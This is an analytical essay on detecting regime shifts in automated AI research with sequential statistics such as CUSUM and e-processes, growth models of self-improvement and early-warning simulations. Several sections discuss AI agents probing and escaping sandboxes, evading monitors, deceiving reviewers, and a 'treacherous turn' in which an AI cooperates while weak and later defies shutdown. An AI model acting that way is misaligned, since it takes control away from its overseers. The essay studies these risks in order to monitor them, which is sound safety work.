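Basic CUSUM requires exact knowledge of f₀ and f₁, but e-processes require less. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. If nothing has changed, its expected value when monitoring stops is at most 1, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. The term is only a few years old, though Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, trace the idea back through most of a century of statistics.

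A sequential change-point test can be pictured as a bet against the claim that agents misbehave in at most 1% of sessions. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. One possible bet doubles the money after a session with misbehaviour and multiplies it by 0.98/0.99 after a session without. At a true rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, it loses money on average. If the claim is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, by a result in probability theory called Ville's inequality. An analyst who raises an alarm only when the money reaches 20 units can therefore check after every session, indefinitely, and keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

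*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) compares two measures of evidence in 10,000 simulations of a fair coin. Each run stopped when the evidence against fairness reached 20, or after 500 tosses. The e-process wrongly rejected fairness in 4.2% of runs, compared with 22.5% for a likelihood ratio that used the maximum-likelihood fit to the data. That ratio exaggerates the evidence against fairness because it fits the alternative to the same tosses it is then tested on.

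The multiplier in the misbehaviour bet is the likelihood ratio from the CUSUM example, but the false alarm guarantee is broader. It holds even if the sessions are dependent or differ from one another, as long as the chance of misbehaviour in the next session is at most 1%, whatever happened in earlier sessions. It also does not depend on what the data look like after a change.

A single e-process would make a poor monitor, however, because the gambler slowly loses money while nothing is wrong. After 10,000 sessions at a rate of exactly 1%, the logarithm of the gambler's money would average about −31. If the rate then doubled, the gambler would need about 8,000 sessions to get back to 1 unit. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) solve this in *E-detectors* by starting a new e-process at every observation and taking either the sum or the maximum. The sum corresponds to the Shiryaev–Roberts rule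 and the maximum to CUSUM, with bets in place of likelihood ratios. An alarm at level A gives an average run length of at least A.

Their example is the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that the team normally lost by at least one point on average and that no game's margin exceeded 80 points. They set A to 1,000 games, more than ten seasons. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. A standard bell-curve model would have fitted those scores poorly because their mean and variance changed from season to season.

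A stricter requirement would limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%. Shin and colleagues show that a test can meet this requirement. However, its detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so a monitor that had run for years without an alarm would respond more slowly than a new one.

### Dependent data

The run-length formulas for CUSUM assume independent observations. If high values tend to follow high values, W can climb for long stretches even when nothing has changed. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, the variance of long sums is about three times what it would be with independent data, which affects false alarms roughly as much as cutting the threshold to a third. By a rough calculation, a CUSUM designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation, with one false alarm per million independent observations, would give one every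 several hundred observations at this autocorrelation.

Autocorrelation also rises during critical slowing down. A CUSUM meant to detect a higher average could therefore raise an alarm because recovery has slowed, even if the average has not changed. That alarm might be a useful warning, but operators who assumed the average had risen would look for the wrong cause.

The usual remedy is to model the dependence between observations. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that scores each observation by its probability given the earlier ones. Another common approach is to remove the autocorrelation first, as *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) does with data from aluminium smelting. Either way, the test's guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

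E-processes only partly solve the problem. Misbehaviour might come in bursts, averaging 1% overall but reaching 10% for an hour after a faulty software update. The false alarm guarantee assumes that the next session's risk is at most 1%, whatever happened before, so it would no longer hold. Such bursts seem likely in practice. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) points out that a language model's interactions form one connected history, because its prompts depend on its earlier answers, on tools and on users who adapt to it.

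### A baseline that moves

A misbehaviour rate could rise harmlessly from 1% to 1.2% because researchers gave agents harder tasks. If a CUSUM is tuned to detect a rate of 2% and its threshold is set to give exactly one false alarm per million sessions at 1%, this drift would shorten the average run length to roughly 70,000 sessions. With the safe threshold h = log A, the average run length would stay above a million, which is a good reason to accept the longer detection delay.

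The same error can arise without any drift. A developer who sees 10 incidents in 1,000 sessions will estimate the baseline at 1%, but the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 1.2%. It takes 10,000 sessions to reduce the standard error to 0.1 percentage points.

Operators can also build the uncertainty into the baseline. If they define normal as any rate up to 1.2%, the guarantee holds despite harmless drift within that range. But each session then provides less evidence of a rise to 2%, and the first-order delay grows from 3,500 sessions to about 6,100.

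Some newer methods do not need a known baseline. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, estimate normal behaviour from a calibration set, a sample collected before monitoring starts. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large set, although 30 examples were enough in their experiments. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) considers every distribution that could have produced the whole record without a change, and measures the evidence for a change against the one that fits best. Users therefore do not have to specify normal behaviour in advance. The method cannot distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones, so a steady, harmless drift would eventually cause an alarm.

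Releasing a new model is the hardest case. Xie argues that after a regime break, developers may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them. But if a developer recalibrated the baseline at each release, a slow deterioration from model to model would count as normal and never trigger an alarm. Keeping one fixed baseline avoids this, but then ordinary differences between models will trigger alarms.

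### A change of unknown form

The false alarm guarantee of an e-process holds even if the bet is on the wrong change, but the test may lose its power to detect the change that occurred. In an example from *Bayes, E-values and Testing*, a gambler bets that a coin lands heads 80% of the time. The coin is unfair but lands heads only 55% of the time, so the gambler steadily loses money. CUSUM has the same weakness. If it is tuned to a jump from 1% to 10% misbehaviour, its sum drifts upwards only when the true rate exceeds about 4%. If the rate only doubled to 2%, the sum would keep falling back to zero.

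One solution is to estimate the size of the change from the data and adjust the threshold for the extra freedom, which takes more computation. Another is to split the money equally among several bets, each on a different size of change. With ten bets, the total is always at least a tenth of what the best bet would have earned with all the money. To first order, this adds log 10, or 2.3, to the 13.8 units of evidence required for A = 1,000,000, so the delay grows by at most about a sixth.

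Unforeseen kinds of change are harder to detect. A monitor that counts sandbox escapes will not detect that agents have begun to deceive their reviewers, however long it runs. Zhou and colleagues let the gambler choose a new feature of the data to bet on at each step, based on all observations so far. The guarantee still holds as long as the choice is made before the next observation and without using the calibration set. But this method can detect only changes that leave a trace in the recorded data.

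### When detection comes early enough

All these tests detect a change after it has begun, so they give early warning only if that change comes before the harm. If agents started probing the limits of their sandbox two weeks before one of them escaped, a monitor that took nine hours to detect the probing would leave people nearly two weeks to respond.

The tests can also monitor an early warning signal such as variance, as ecologists have done in whole-lake experiments. Detection delay matters even more here, because rolling estimates respond slowly and detection has to happen between the first measurable weakening and the shift.

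## Models of the self-improvement loop: what kind of shift to expect

Whether recovery would slow before a regime shift in automated AI research depends on how strongly a gain or flaw in one model carries over to the next. Researchers have worked this out in some detail for capability. There is much less work on behaviour, which bears more directly on control, so we have to rely on a toy model for it.

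### When gains reproduce themselves

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats an AI developer, including its human researchers, as one feedback loop. Capability, x, measures on a logarithmic scale how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen. Four quantities shape its growth:

- The gain, G, is the proportional rise in research productivity that one more unit of capability could bring.
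- The transmitted share, c, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration and reaches the successor.
- The hardness, H, is the rate at which further progress becomes more difficult as capability rises.
- The delay, T, is the time before an improvement comes back as faster research.

The model combines them in one equation:

dx/dt = r × f(x) × exp(Φ(x(t − T)))

Here r is the baseline pace set by people and computing power, and f shrinks at rate H as research gets harder. Φ, the accumulated boost from AI, grows at rate cG and depends on capability a time T earlier.

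Suppose progress is moving at speed v and a lucky discovery lifts capability a small distance y above its expected path. Research is now slightly harder, which pulls capability back towards the path. But the better AI also speeds up research after the delay, which pushes capability further away:

dy/dt = −vH × y(t) + vcG × y(t − T)

The two effects balance when cG equals H. Burtsev therefore defines a reproduction number, R = cG/H, much like the one used for infections. The effect of the discovery fades if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. For example, with a gain (G) of 3, a transmitted share (c) of one half and a hardness (H) of 2, R is 0.75, so the effect fades.

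The speed v multiplies both terms, so hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the threshold. Progress can therefore be rapid before R passes 1, and it can still look ordinary when R does.

### How slowly a disturbance would fade

With no delay, disturbances fade at rate k = vH(1 − R). This falls smoothly to zero as R approaches 1, so the theory of critical slowing down applies in principle, with deviations from a moving trend in place of deviations from a steady state. The delay slows recovery further. Near the threshold, Burtsev's approximation amounts to

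k ≈ vH(1 − R) / (1 + vHRT)

Burtsev does not calculate recovery times, but they follow from the equation for y. The paper's scenarios start with a baseline pace of 1/24 per year, a hardness of 2 and a delay of half a year, so vH is about 0.083 per year. The table gives solutions to the equation for that value and for higher ones, all with the same delay.

| vH, per year | Recovery time at R = 0.5 | Recovery time at R = 0.9 |
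|---|---|---|
| 0.083 (starting value) | 25 years | 125 years |
| 1 | 2.6 years | 15 years |
| 10 | 0.9 years | 5.7 years |
| Unlimited | 0.7 years | 4.7 years |

With the starting values, the variance around the trend would eventually rise about fivefold between R = 0.5 and R = 0.9, but this would take roughly a century. Burtsev chose the baseline pace so that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across human work, would arrive in 2050 without feedback. That date matched expert surveys but now looks slow, so the lower rows are more realistic.

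Extra throughput speeds recovery only up to a point. In the last row, the delay alone determines the length of each cycle, which is half a year, and each cycle multiplies the disturbance by R. At R = 0.9, recovery takes nine and a half cycles however many chips a developer buys. Shortening the cycle does help. With vH at 10 and a delay of 18 days, recovery at R = 0.9 would take about a year and a half.

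R can also change much faster than the fluctuations can respond. In the scenario that Burtsev calls "weak supercriticality", R starts at 0.75, where recovery takes about 50 years. When the model is integrated numerically, R passes 1 in under three years. Even if the variance had already settled at its long-run level, it would rise by only about 6% in that time. The speed of progress would also give little warning, since it changes by only about 1% during the roughly five years that R stays above 1.

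In theory, we could tell whether R is above 1 without studying fluctuations, by checking whether progress is speeding up. If the baseline pace is constant and there is no delay, progress slows down while R is below 1 and speeds up once R is above 1. But developers keep adding staff and chips, which can make progress accelerate at any value of R.

Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none has crossed it alone. Suppose two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each also picks up improvements from the other with a strength of 0.4. An advance that both share has a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 and grows, while a gap between them has a reproduction number of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and closes quickly. Comparing each company with the industry average, a natural way to remove outside shocks, would also remove the shared part of the signal, which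 is the only part that has stopped recovering from disturbances.

### The economic estimate

Cunningham and colleagues arrive at nearly the same threshold from growth economics. Their condition for acceleration without extra people or computing power multiplies three effects:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given capability. If x in Burtsev's model is the logarithm of this efficiency, the product equals R.

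They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the effect of efficiency on capability at about 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For R to exceed 1, each point must therefore raise staff productivity by more than 1/6.5, which is their 15% threshold. Their estimate of 9% assumes that staff became four times as productive while models gained 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives R ≈ 0.6.

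Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure, which comes from a survey of Anthropic staff, is very likely too high. But the 9% figure is an average since February 2025, and they expect the latest value to be higher. Given this uncertainty, R could plausibly be much closer to 1 than 0.6.

Their figures also suggest a more realistic recovery time. If efficiency triples each year, and doubling research effort at most doubles the rate of discovery, vH is at most about 1.1 per year. With R at 0.6 and a half-year delay, a disturbance would take at least three years to fade. That is much shorter than 25 years, but the era of coding agents has not yet lasted even three years. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out only in February 2025.

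Loops without people in them appear to be further below the threshold. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), a review of self-improving language models, reports that most such loops soon stop improving. Models that repeatedly criticise and revise their own answers plateau after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often get worse. The review connects this to John von Neumann's idea, developed in the late 1940s, that machines that build machines produce simpler ones below some critical size, while above it the process can become explosive. An AI company supplies the outside feedback that these loops lack, so its R could be considerably higher.

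Even if R passes 1, it may not stay above it. In Burtsev's model, research becomes so hard near the limit of a given approach that R falls back below 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. If training consists of two steps that cost the same, making one free only halves the total cost. Recovery would slow near R = 1 at the end of such a spurt as well as at the start, so an alarm could sound just as the acceleration was ending.

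A bigger limitation for early warning is that both papers model capability, not control. Cunningham and colleagues mention misalignment only briefly, as a risk that grows when developers have less time to build safeguards. At R = 1 the system doesn't jump to a different state, and people may still be able to stop the loop. They could also lose control at R = 0.6 if a capable model began to evade them. How capability recovers after a lucky discovery would therefore be the wrong thing to watch, even if someone could measure it well.

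### A toy model of inherited behaviour

The same reasoning can apply to behaviour. Let d be the distance between how a model behaves and how its developers want it to behave. Suppose each model inherits a fraction a of its predecessor's deviation and adds a fresh, independent error e:

next d = a × d + e

This is an illustration that nobody has fitted to a series of real models. If the fresh errors have variance s², the variance V of the deviations stops changing when V = a²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − a²). The lag-1 autocorrelation is a. The table sets s² to 1.

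| Inherited fraction, a | Share of a deviation left after four cycles | Variance | Average deviation if fresh errors average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 66% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | Rises by 1 each cycle | Rises by 1 each cycle |

Deviations die out when a is below 1, persist when it equals 1, and grow when it is above 1. As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, variance and autocorrelation both increase, as the theory of critical slowing down predicts. But if new errors tend to go in one direction, the average deviation rises fivefold over that range, while the standard deviation only doubles. A CUSUM on the average could then be more useful than a test for rising variance.

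Human oversight would help to determine a. Suppose that each successor would exaggerate its predecessor's deviations by 20% without oversight, but that developers remove half of every deviation before release. Then a = 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and deviations die out. If developers gradually become overwhelmed until they remove only a sixth, a rises to 1. This is the most favourable case for early warning, because recovery slows gradually as people lose the ability to correct the system.

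A developer could also estimate *a* directly by planting a small, harmless quirk in one model and measuring how much of it survives in the successor. This would avoid waiting for enough natural fluctuations to accumulate, although a harmless quirk might not be inherited in the same way as a dangerous one.

### Would deviations shrink or grow?

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives an optimistic answer. A corrigible system, in his sense, helps people notice and fix its mistakes. An ordinary agent with slightly distorted preferences would build successors with the same distortion, or a worse one. A corrigible agent would want its successors to share its overseer's preferences, even if it understood them imperfectly. Small errors would then shrink from one generation to the next, which means a is below 1 in the toy model.

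A later reply, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, objects that this process corrects only faults that someone can detect. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will fix every leak they see, but lake tests won't reveal how the ship behaves in an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Developers could train away visible misbehaviour but leave its underlying cause, which could surface when the AI has more power or has thought longer about its goals.

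In the toy model, this would split d into two parts. The visible part might have a = 0.5 and fade quickly, while the hidden part had a = 1 and accumulated. A monitor that measured only the visible part would show healthy recovery throughout. The two arguments are compatible, since Christiano's picture could be right only about the errors people find, in which case improving the tests would matter more than improving the statistics.

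Some evidence shows that deviations can grow. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) gave a language model a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent", and trained it to answer without the cue as it would have answered with it. Each updated model became the teacher for the next step. At the start, the model refused or safely answered all 20 harmful requests used in training. Its compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% by the selected stage of training.

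The researchers suspect that the cue slightly shifts the first words of an answer and that repetition amplifies the shift. Another cue, "Do not help with my request", did not make the model less safe, and neither did training on randomly chosen harmless requests. Deviations can apparently grow in some directions and fade in others. The experiment's steps all took place within one training process, and no developer checked and corrected each new version, so the experiment does not measure *a* between commercial releases.

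If a is above 1 from the start, as the experiment suggests it can be, the system never approaches a threshold, so there is no slowing recovery to detect. The average deviation still grows with each step, so a sequential test might raise an alarm before the deviation becomes severe.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead models alignment as a stock between 0 and 1. Safety work adds to the stock, while a widening gap between what AI agents can measure and what people can check reduces it. In the equation, the reduction does not depend on how much alignment remains, so the stock does not tend to return to a steady level. Such a system would drift downwards without any change in its recovery rate. Analysts could look for the drift itself, but the gap that causes it would also make alignment harder to measure.

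*SAHOO* (2026) proposes a Goal Drift Index to measure deviations between self-improvement cycles. The index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution of a system's output. Such an index could supply values of d, but it would mix harmful changes with ordinary differences between successive models.

### A model that waits

Deviations may also stay at zero until a model becomes powerful enough to profit from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn" in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from a 2014 book. The AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it, and then pursues its own goals without warning once it is strong enough. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum entry, explains that such a system no longer needs trade or goodwill once it can take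 what it wants and resist being switched off.

A system that defies its operators only when it expects to gain from doing so would give no gradual sign in its behaviour. Suppose it values cooperation at 1, successful defiance at 10 and failed defiance at 0. Defiance then has the higher expected value only if its chance of success exceeds 10%, so the system cooperates fully at 9% and defies its operators at 11%. Even if that chance had risen steadily for years, the record of its behaviour before the threshold would be flat, with no growing variance or slower recovery from disturbances.

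The safety record might even improve before a treacherous turn. Bostrom imagines years in which smarter self-driving vehicles and other robots have fewer accidents, so people conclude that greater intelligence makes AI safer. The turn can also happen without long-term deception. An AI built to make its sponsor happy might do so in ordinary ways until it became clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

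The main argument against a completely silent turn is that real systems make mistakes. Suppose many AI agents estimate their chance of success, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around the true value. When the true chance is 4%, about 2% of the agents would already think defiance worthwhile. At 7%, about 16% would. Many failed attempts would therefore come before the first successful one. The misbehaviour that developers and evaluators documented in 2025 and 2026 is more consistent with this pattern than with perfect behaviour until the last moment.

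But early failures can also make later ones harder to detect. If developers train against every attempt they catch, the remaining systems may be those that judge their chances of success more accurately. Scatter in agents' estimates of those chances also gives little protection if the agents are copies of one model with the same estimate. *SAHOO* leaves open how well its drift detection would withstand a system that tried to defeat it.

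If a treacherous turn is possible, the useful series to track is the chance that defiance would succeed, because it changes gradually. Developers can approximate it by testing how often models evade monitors or escape sandboxes when told to try. These tests measure ability, not intention, and a model that hides its intentions might also hide its ability.

### Abrupt changes in method

A new training method could change behaviour suddenly, even if no model is waiting for an opportunity. In the toy model, the developer might introduce one large new error, or raise *a* from 0.5 to 1.2 in a single cycle. Earlier deviations would contain no information about the change, because its cause did not yet exist.

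Burtsev's model allows a similar jump in capability. In its weak scenario, R is about 0.74 when an approach to AI research has used up half its potential. A breakthrough that raises the ceiling by half makes research easier again and moves R straight to about 1.49. Because R skips the values just below 1, recovery does not slow before the jump.

This kind of shift is easier to manage than a treacherous turn because developers usually know when they adopt a new method and can repeat their safety tests before giving the new model more freedom. The danger is greater if AI systems choose and apply the changes themselves, or if a seemingly routine change turns out to matter. For example, the word "Excellent" undermined a model's refusals, which few researchers would have expected.

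### A loop that outruns its monitors

A gradual signal is also useless if too few measurements arrive before the shift. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that bigger jumps between models would leave society no opportunity to learn from the problems of intermediate ones. Ord also shows that if each improvement cycle takes a fixed time, capability can grow faster than exponentially but cannot become infinite in a finite time. Even with that limit, capability could rise greatly over a few measurements. If each cycle adds the square of current capability, a starting value of 1 becomes 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, and a monitor with one reading per model would have only five data points.

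Shorter cycles create the opposite problem, with plenty of readings but little time to act on them. Ord discusses a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many cycles fit into four years. If a test needed six cycles to detect a change that happened at the start, its alarm would come about three weeks before the end of the four years.

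Burtsev's fastest scenario starts with R at 3.75, above the threshold, so it doesn't show the approach to it. AGI arrives after 4.5 years, and artificial superintelligence follows 0.45 years later, which is less than the loop's half-year delay. The step from AGI to superintelligence takes almost 12 years in the weak scenario and 72 years without feedback. Burtsev presents these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain or the hardness.

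Practical limits make the most extreme versions of the loop unlikely. Ord thinks cycles are highly unlikely to become arbitrarily short, because training and testing a model take time. Limited computing power and electricity, as well as slow experiments, could also hold the loop back. Monitoring doesn't have to wait for the next model, because activity logs accumulate within a single cycle. But these logs record how the current model behaves at work and may contain little evidence about the successor it is helping to build.

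## Simulations: false alarms and the amount of data needed

In a simulation, researchers know which systems will go through a regime shift, so they can count how often a warning is right. If the self-improvement loop did slow down before a shift, simulations would show roughly how reliable an alarm could be and how many measurements it would need. Simulations tend to make the methods look better than they are, because the simulated systems usually behave as the theory predicts.

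### Error rates when the theory holds

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, simulated a population whose individuals are born and die at random in a slowly worsening environment. Toxicity causes extra deaths, starting at 100 per unit of time and rising by 0.09 each unit. They recorded the population 40 times over 500 time units, a typical amount of data for ecology. With the published parameters, extra deaths reach 145 by the last record, while the fold is at about 202. The recovery rate therefore falls only from about 0.41 to 0.36 over the recorded period, leaving little slowing to detect.

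They then compared two models of the fluctuations. In the stable model, the restoring pull is constant. In the drifting model, the system moves steadily towards a fold. The comparison took four steps:

1. They fitted both models to the record and scored how much better the drifting one fitted (twice the difference in log-likelihood).
2. They simulated 500 new records from each fitted model.
3. They refitted both models to all 1,000 records and scored each one in the same way.
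4. They plotted an ROC curve, counting alarms on drifting records as hits and alarms on stable records as false alarms.

They also ran the usual indicators on records simulated in this way, using a window half the length of the series, and measured the trend in each indicator with Kendall's tau. They then repeated everything for two real records, one of 16 counts of water fleas in a laboratory tank that experimenters were pushing towards collapse and the other of 121 measurements from an Antarctic ice core.

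| Record | Points | Hits at 5% false alarms: variance | Hits at 5% false alarms: model comparison | False alarms at 90% hits: variance | False alarms at 90% hits: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

A variance alarm set to catch 90% of the approaching collapses in the simulated case also goes off for 49% of the stable systems. Random guessing would catch 5% of collapses at a 5% false alarm rate, and 90% at a 90% rate. The model comparison is much better than the variance alarm when false alarms must be rare, but slightly worse at 90% detection. For the two real records, rising variance is close to useless as a warning.

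The perfect score for the ice core shows only that the two fitted models produce very different records. It would not hold if the real climate followed neither model. The model comparison also benefits from counting a drift in the average as evidence, since the steady state in the drifting model moves as the fold approaches. This advantage might not carry over to AI research, where averages drift all the time for harmless reasons.

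The drifting model scored best on all three records by the Akaike information criterion, a common way to choose between models. That criterion gives no error rate, so an analyst who relied on it would not have known how much the three cases differed.

### Trends that appear from nothing

Many researchers skip the simulations and apply a standard trend test, the Mann–Kendall test, to the rolling indicator. Gamot, Thibeau-Sutre and Van Dooren (2026), in *On the robustness of Mann-Kendall tests used to forecast critical transitions*, measured how often this gives a false alarm by simulating stable systems for 100 time points and calculating autocorrelation in windows of half that length. The false alarm rate should have been 5% but was more than 50%, even with versions of the test that correct for autocorrelated data.

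The cause is again the overlap between windows. Tau tends to be strongly positive or strongly negative, whereas the test assumes a bell curve around zero. A longer record hardly helps, because the problem depends mainly on the share of the record that each window covers. Moving the window in bigger steps reduced the false alarms but left the rate well above 5%. Researchers have nevertheless used such tests on subjects as different as bipolar disorder and the star Betelgeuse. Gamot and colleagues recommend dropping these tests and suggest several replacements, including comparing tau with values from simulated stable series, as in the pasture example.

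Even a sound test can detect a real trend unrelated to a tipping point, as in the grazing model with a smooth decline. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, found the same in a simple model of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation. Variance and autocorrelation rose with p-values below 0.01 whether the circulation collapsed or declined smoothly.

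The simulations also produced false warnings from pure noise. In one example, the underlying value stayed flat for the first half of the record and then rose, but the instrument registered only values above a cut-off. Both indicators rose, with p-values below 0.01. Tests for AI misbehaviour could easily have a similar cut-off. If most models score zero and a slowly growing tendency then starts to register, the scores will begin to fluctuate. Developers should investigate such a change, but it wouldn't show that recovery had slowed.

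### Studying only the systems that collapsed

A method can also look good because of the cases chosen to test it. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a California trial. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the court convicted a defendant who matched it. The state's Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 1968. Even if each innocent person is very unlikely to match, several among millions might, so someone who matches may still have a substantial chance of being innocent.

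To show the same mistake in early warning research, they simulated a population in an environment that never worsened. Over 50,000 time units, 266 runs collapsed by chance. (The paper gives the total number of runs as both 20,000 and 1,000. Its stated collapse probability of about 1% fits 20,000.) They then applied the usual procedure to the 500 time points leading up to each collapse.

Kendall's tau was more often strongly positive in these runs than in a random sample of all runs, for both variance and autocorrelation. The paper shows this in graphs but gives no percentage for the extra false alarms. A second model, with two non-zero stable states, had a similar bias. The model comparison did better, since none of the 266 runs gave an estimated drift towards a fold that differed from zero, but according to the paper it may still be affected by this bias.

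The excursion that ends in collapse causes the bias. Cutting the record off before the excursion starts is difficult because it requires knowing where the steady state is, and the steady state moves if the system really is approaching a fold.

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) points out another, simpler problem with studying only failures. Doing so measures how often a warning comes before a shift but reveals little about how often the same warning comes when no shift follows. In the 40-point example, a variance alarm would go off before 90 of 100 collapses, but also in 49 of 100 stable systems. Anyone who searches the logs of past AI incidents for rising variance will need to search uneventful periods in the same way.

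### Neural networks trained on simulated transitions

Variance and autocorrelation capture only a small part of the information in a time series. Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a neural network to find other patterns as well. There are far too few real transitions to train on, so they generated random pairs of equations, searched them for bifurcations and simulated the approach to each one. They made 500,000 series of 500 points and 200,000 series of 1,500 points. The network learned to classify a series as approaching a fold, Hopf or transcritical bifurcation, or none of these.

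On new series from the same generator, the network's F1 score was 84.2% for the shorter series and 88.2% for the longer ones. This score combines the share of the network's positive classifications that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

The method might work on unfamiliar systems because very different systems behave alike near a bifurcation. Bury and colleagues tested it on three models from ecology and epidemiology and on three kinds of real data: Mediterranean sediments, ancient climate records, and a heated tube that begins to oscillate loudly. The network clearly beat both variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons and roughly tied with autocorrelation on the ancient climate records.

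The remaining comparison used a model of an infectious disease in a population that could refuse vaccination. All the methods did little better than guessing when applied to the number of infected people. The researchers did find a warning when they tracked support for vaccination instead, so the choice of variable mattered more here than the choice of method.

The tests on real data were easier than actual forecasting. The researchers picked those records because earlier studies had argued that they showed critical slowing down. For ancient climates, they compared seven real transitions with 70 stable series generated by a simple statistical model fitted to the start of each record, so the false alarm rate was measured on simulated series rather than real stable climates. The heated tube was a fairer test because the experimenters had also recorded it at constant voltage.

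Fabian Dablander and Thomas Bury, the original study's lead author, reported in 2022 that the network needed series detrended in the same way as its training data. In *Reply to Dablander and Bury*, Bauch and Anand, who had also worked on the original study, agreed that the network had learned features of the smoothing filter as well as features of bifurcations. They compared it to an image classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog after one pixel changes. Using the same filter throughout solves this problem, but the random equations may not resemble AI research in all the ways that matter.

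Later networks have extended the approach. *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) reports reliable predictions of real transitions, from rapid climate change to collapsing populations. *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2025) describes a network designed to handle irregularly spaced data, which would suit AI models released at irregular intervals. But Du Plessis and colleagues conclude in their October 2026 review that such classifiers remain prone to false alarms, especially on cases unlike their training data.

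*Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* shows that autocorrelation can fall before some transitions in systems that change in steps, as AI systems do over self-improvement cycles. In the toy model of inherited behaviour, this would happen if developers overcorrected, so that each model deviated in the opposite direction from its predecessor. The inherited fraction *a* would then be negative. As *a* went from −0.5 to −0.9, variance would rise from 1.3 to 5.3, just as it does when *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.9. But autocorrelation would fall from −0.5 to −0.9, so an analyst waiting for both indicators to rise would miss the approaching transition.

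Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, tries to avoid false alarms by giving a warning only if a power law fits the rise in variance better than a straight line does, because variance should follow a power law near a bifurcation. To use this method, the analyst has to know which outside condition is pushing the system and plot variance against it, but nobody knows what that condition is for automated research.

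### How many cycles a warning would take

In the worked example of a fold, autocorrelation rose from 0.37 to 0.78 as the recovery rate fell to a quarter of its starting value. Suppose a developer takes one measurement per self-improvement cycle and compares an early window of n cycles with a later one. An estimate of autocorrelation φ from n points has a variance of roughly (1 − φ²)/n. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs

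n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [(1 − 0.37²) + (1 − 0.78²)] / (0.78 − 0.37)² ≈ 46

In a standard normal distribution, 5% of values lie above 1.645 and 80% lie below 0.842. Two windows of 46 cycles each make 92 cycles.

The figure of 46 points per window is optimistic. Ordinary least-squares estimates of autocorrelation from short series are too low by about (1 + 3φ)/n. With 46 points, that is about 0.05 in the early window and 0.07 in the later one, so the estimated difference between the windows shrinks and the chance of detection falls to about 75%. Getting back to 80% takes about 52 points per window. A two-sided test, needed if autocorrelation might fall, takes about 59 even without the bias. The bell-curve approximation is also rough for so few points, particularly when autocorrelation is high.

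The formula also assumes that autocorrelation jumps from one value to the other between the windows. If it rises steadily instead, it averages about 0.47 in the first window and 0.68 in the second. This halves the gap, which roughly quadruples the data required, to about 194 points per window.

| Test | Total cycles | Years at 2 cycles a year | Years at 4 a year | Years at 12 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
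| One-sided, sudden rise | 92 | 46 | 23 | 7.7 |
| The same, allowing for bias | 104 | 52 | 26 | 8.7 |
| Two-sided, sudden rise | 118 | 59 | 30 | 9.8 |
| One-sided, steady rise | 388 | 194 | 97 | 32 |

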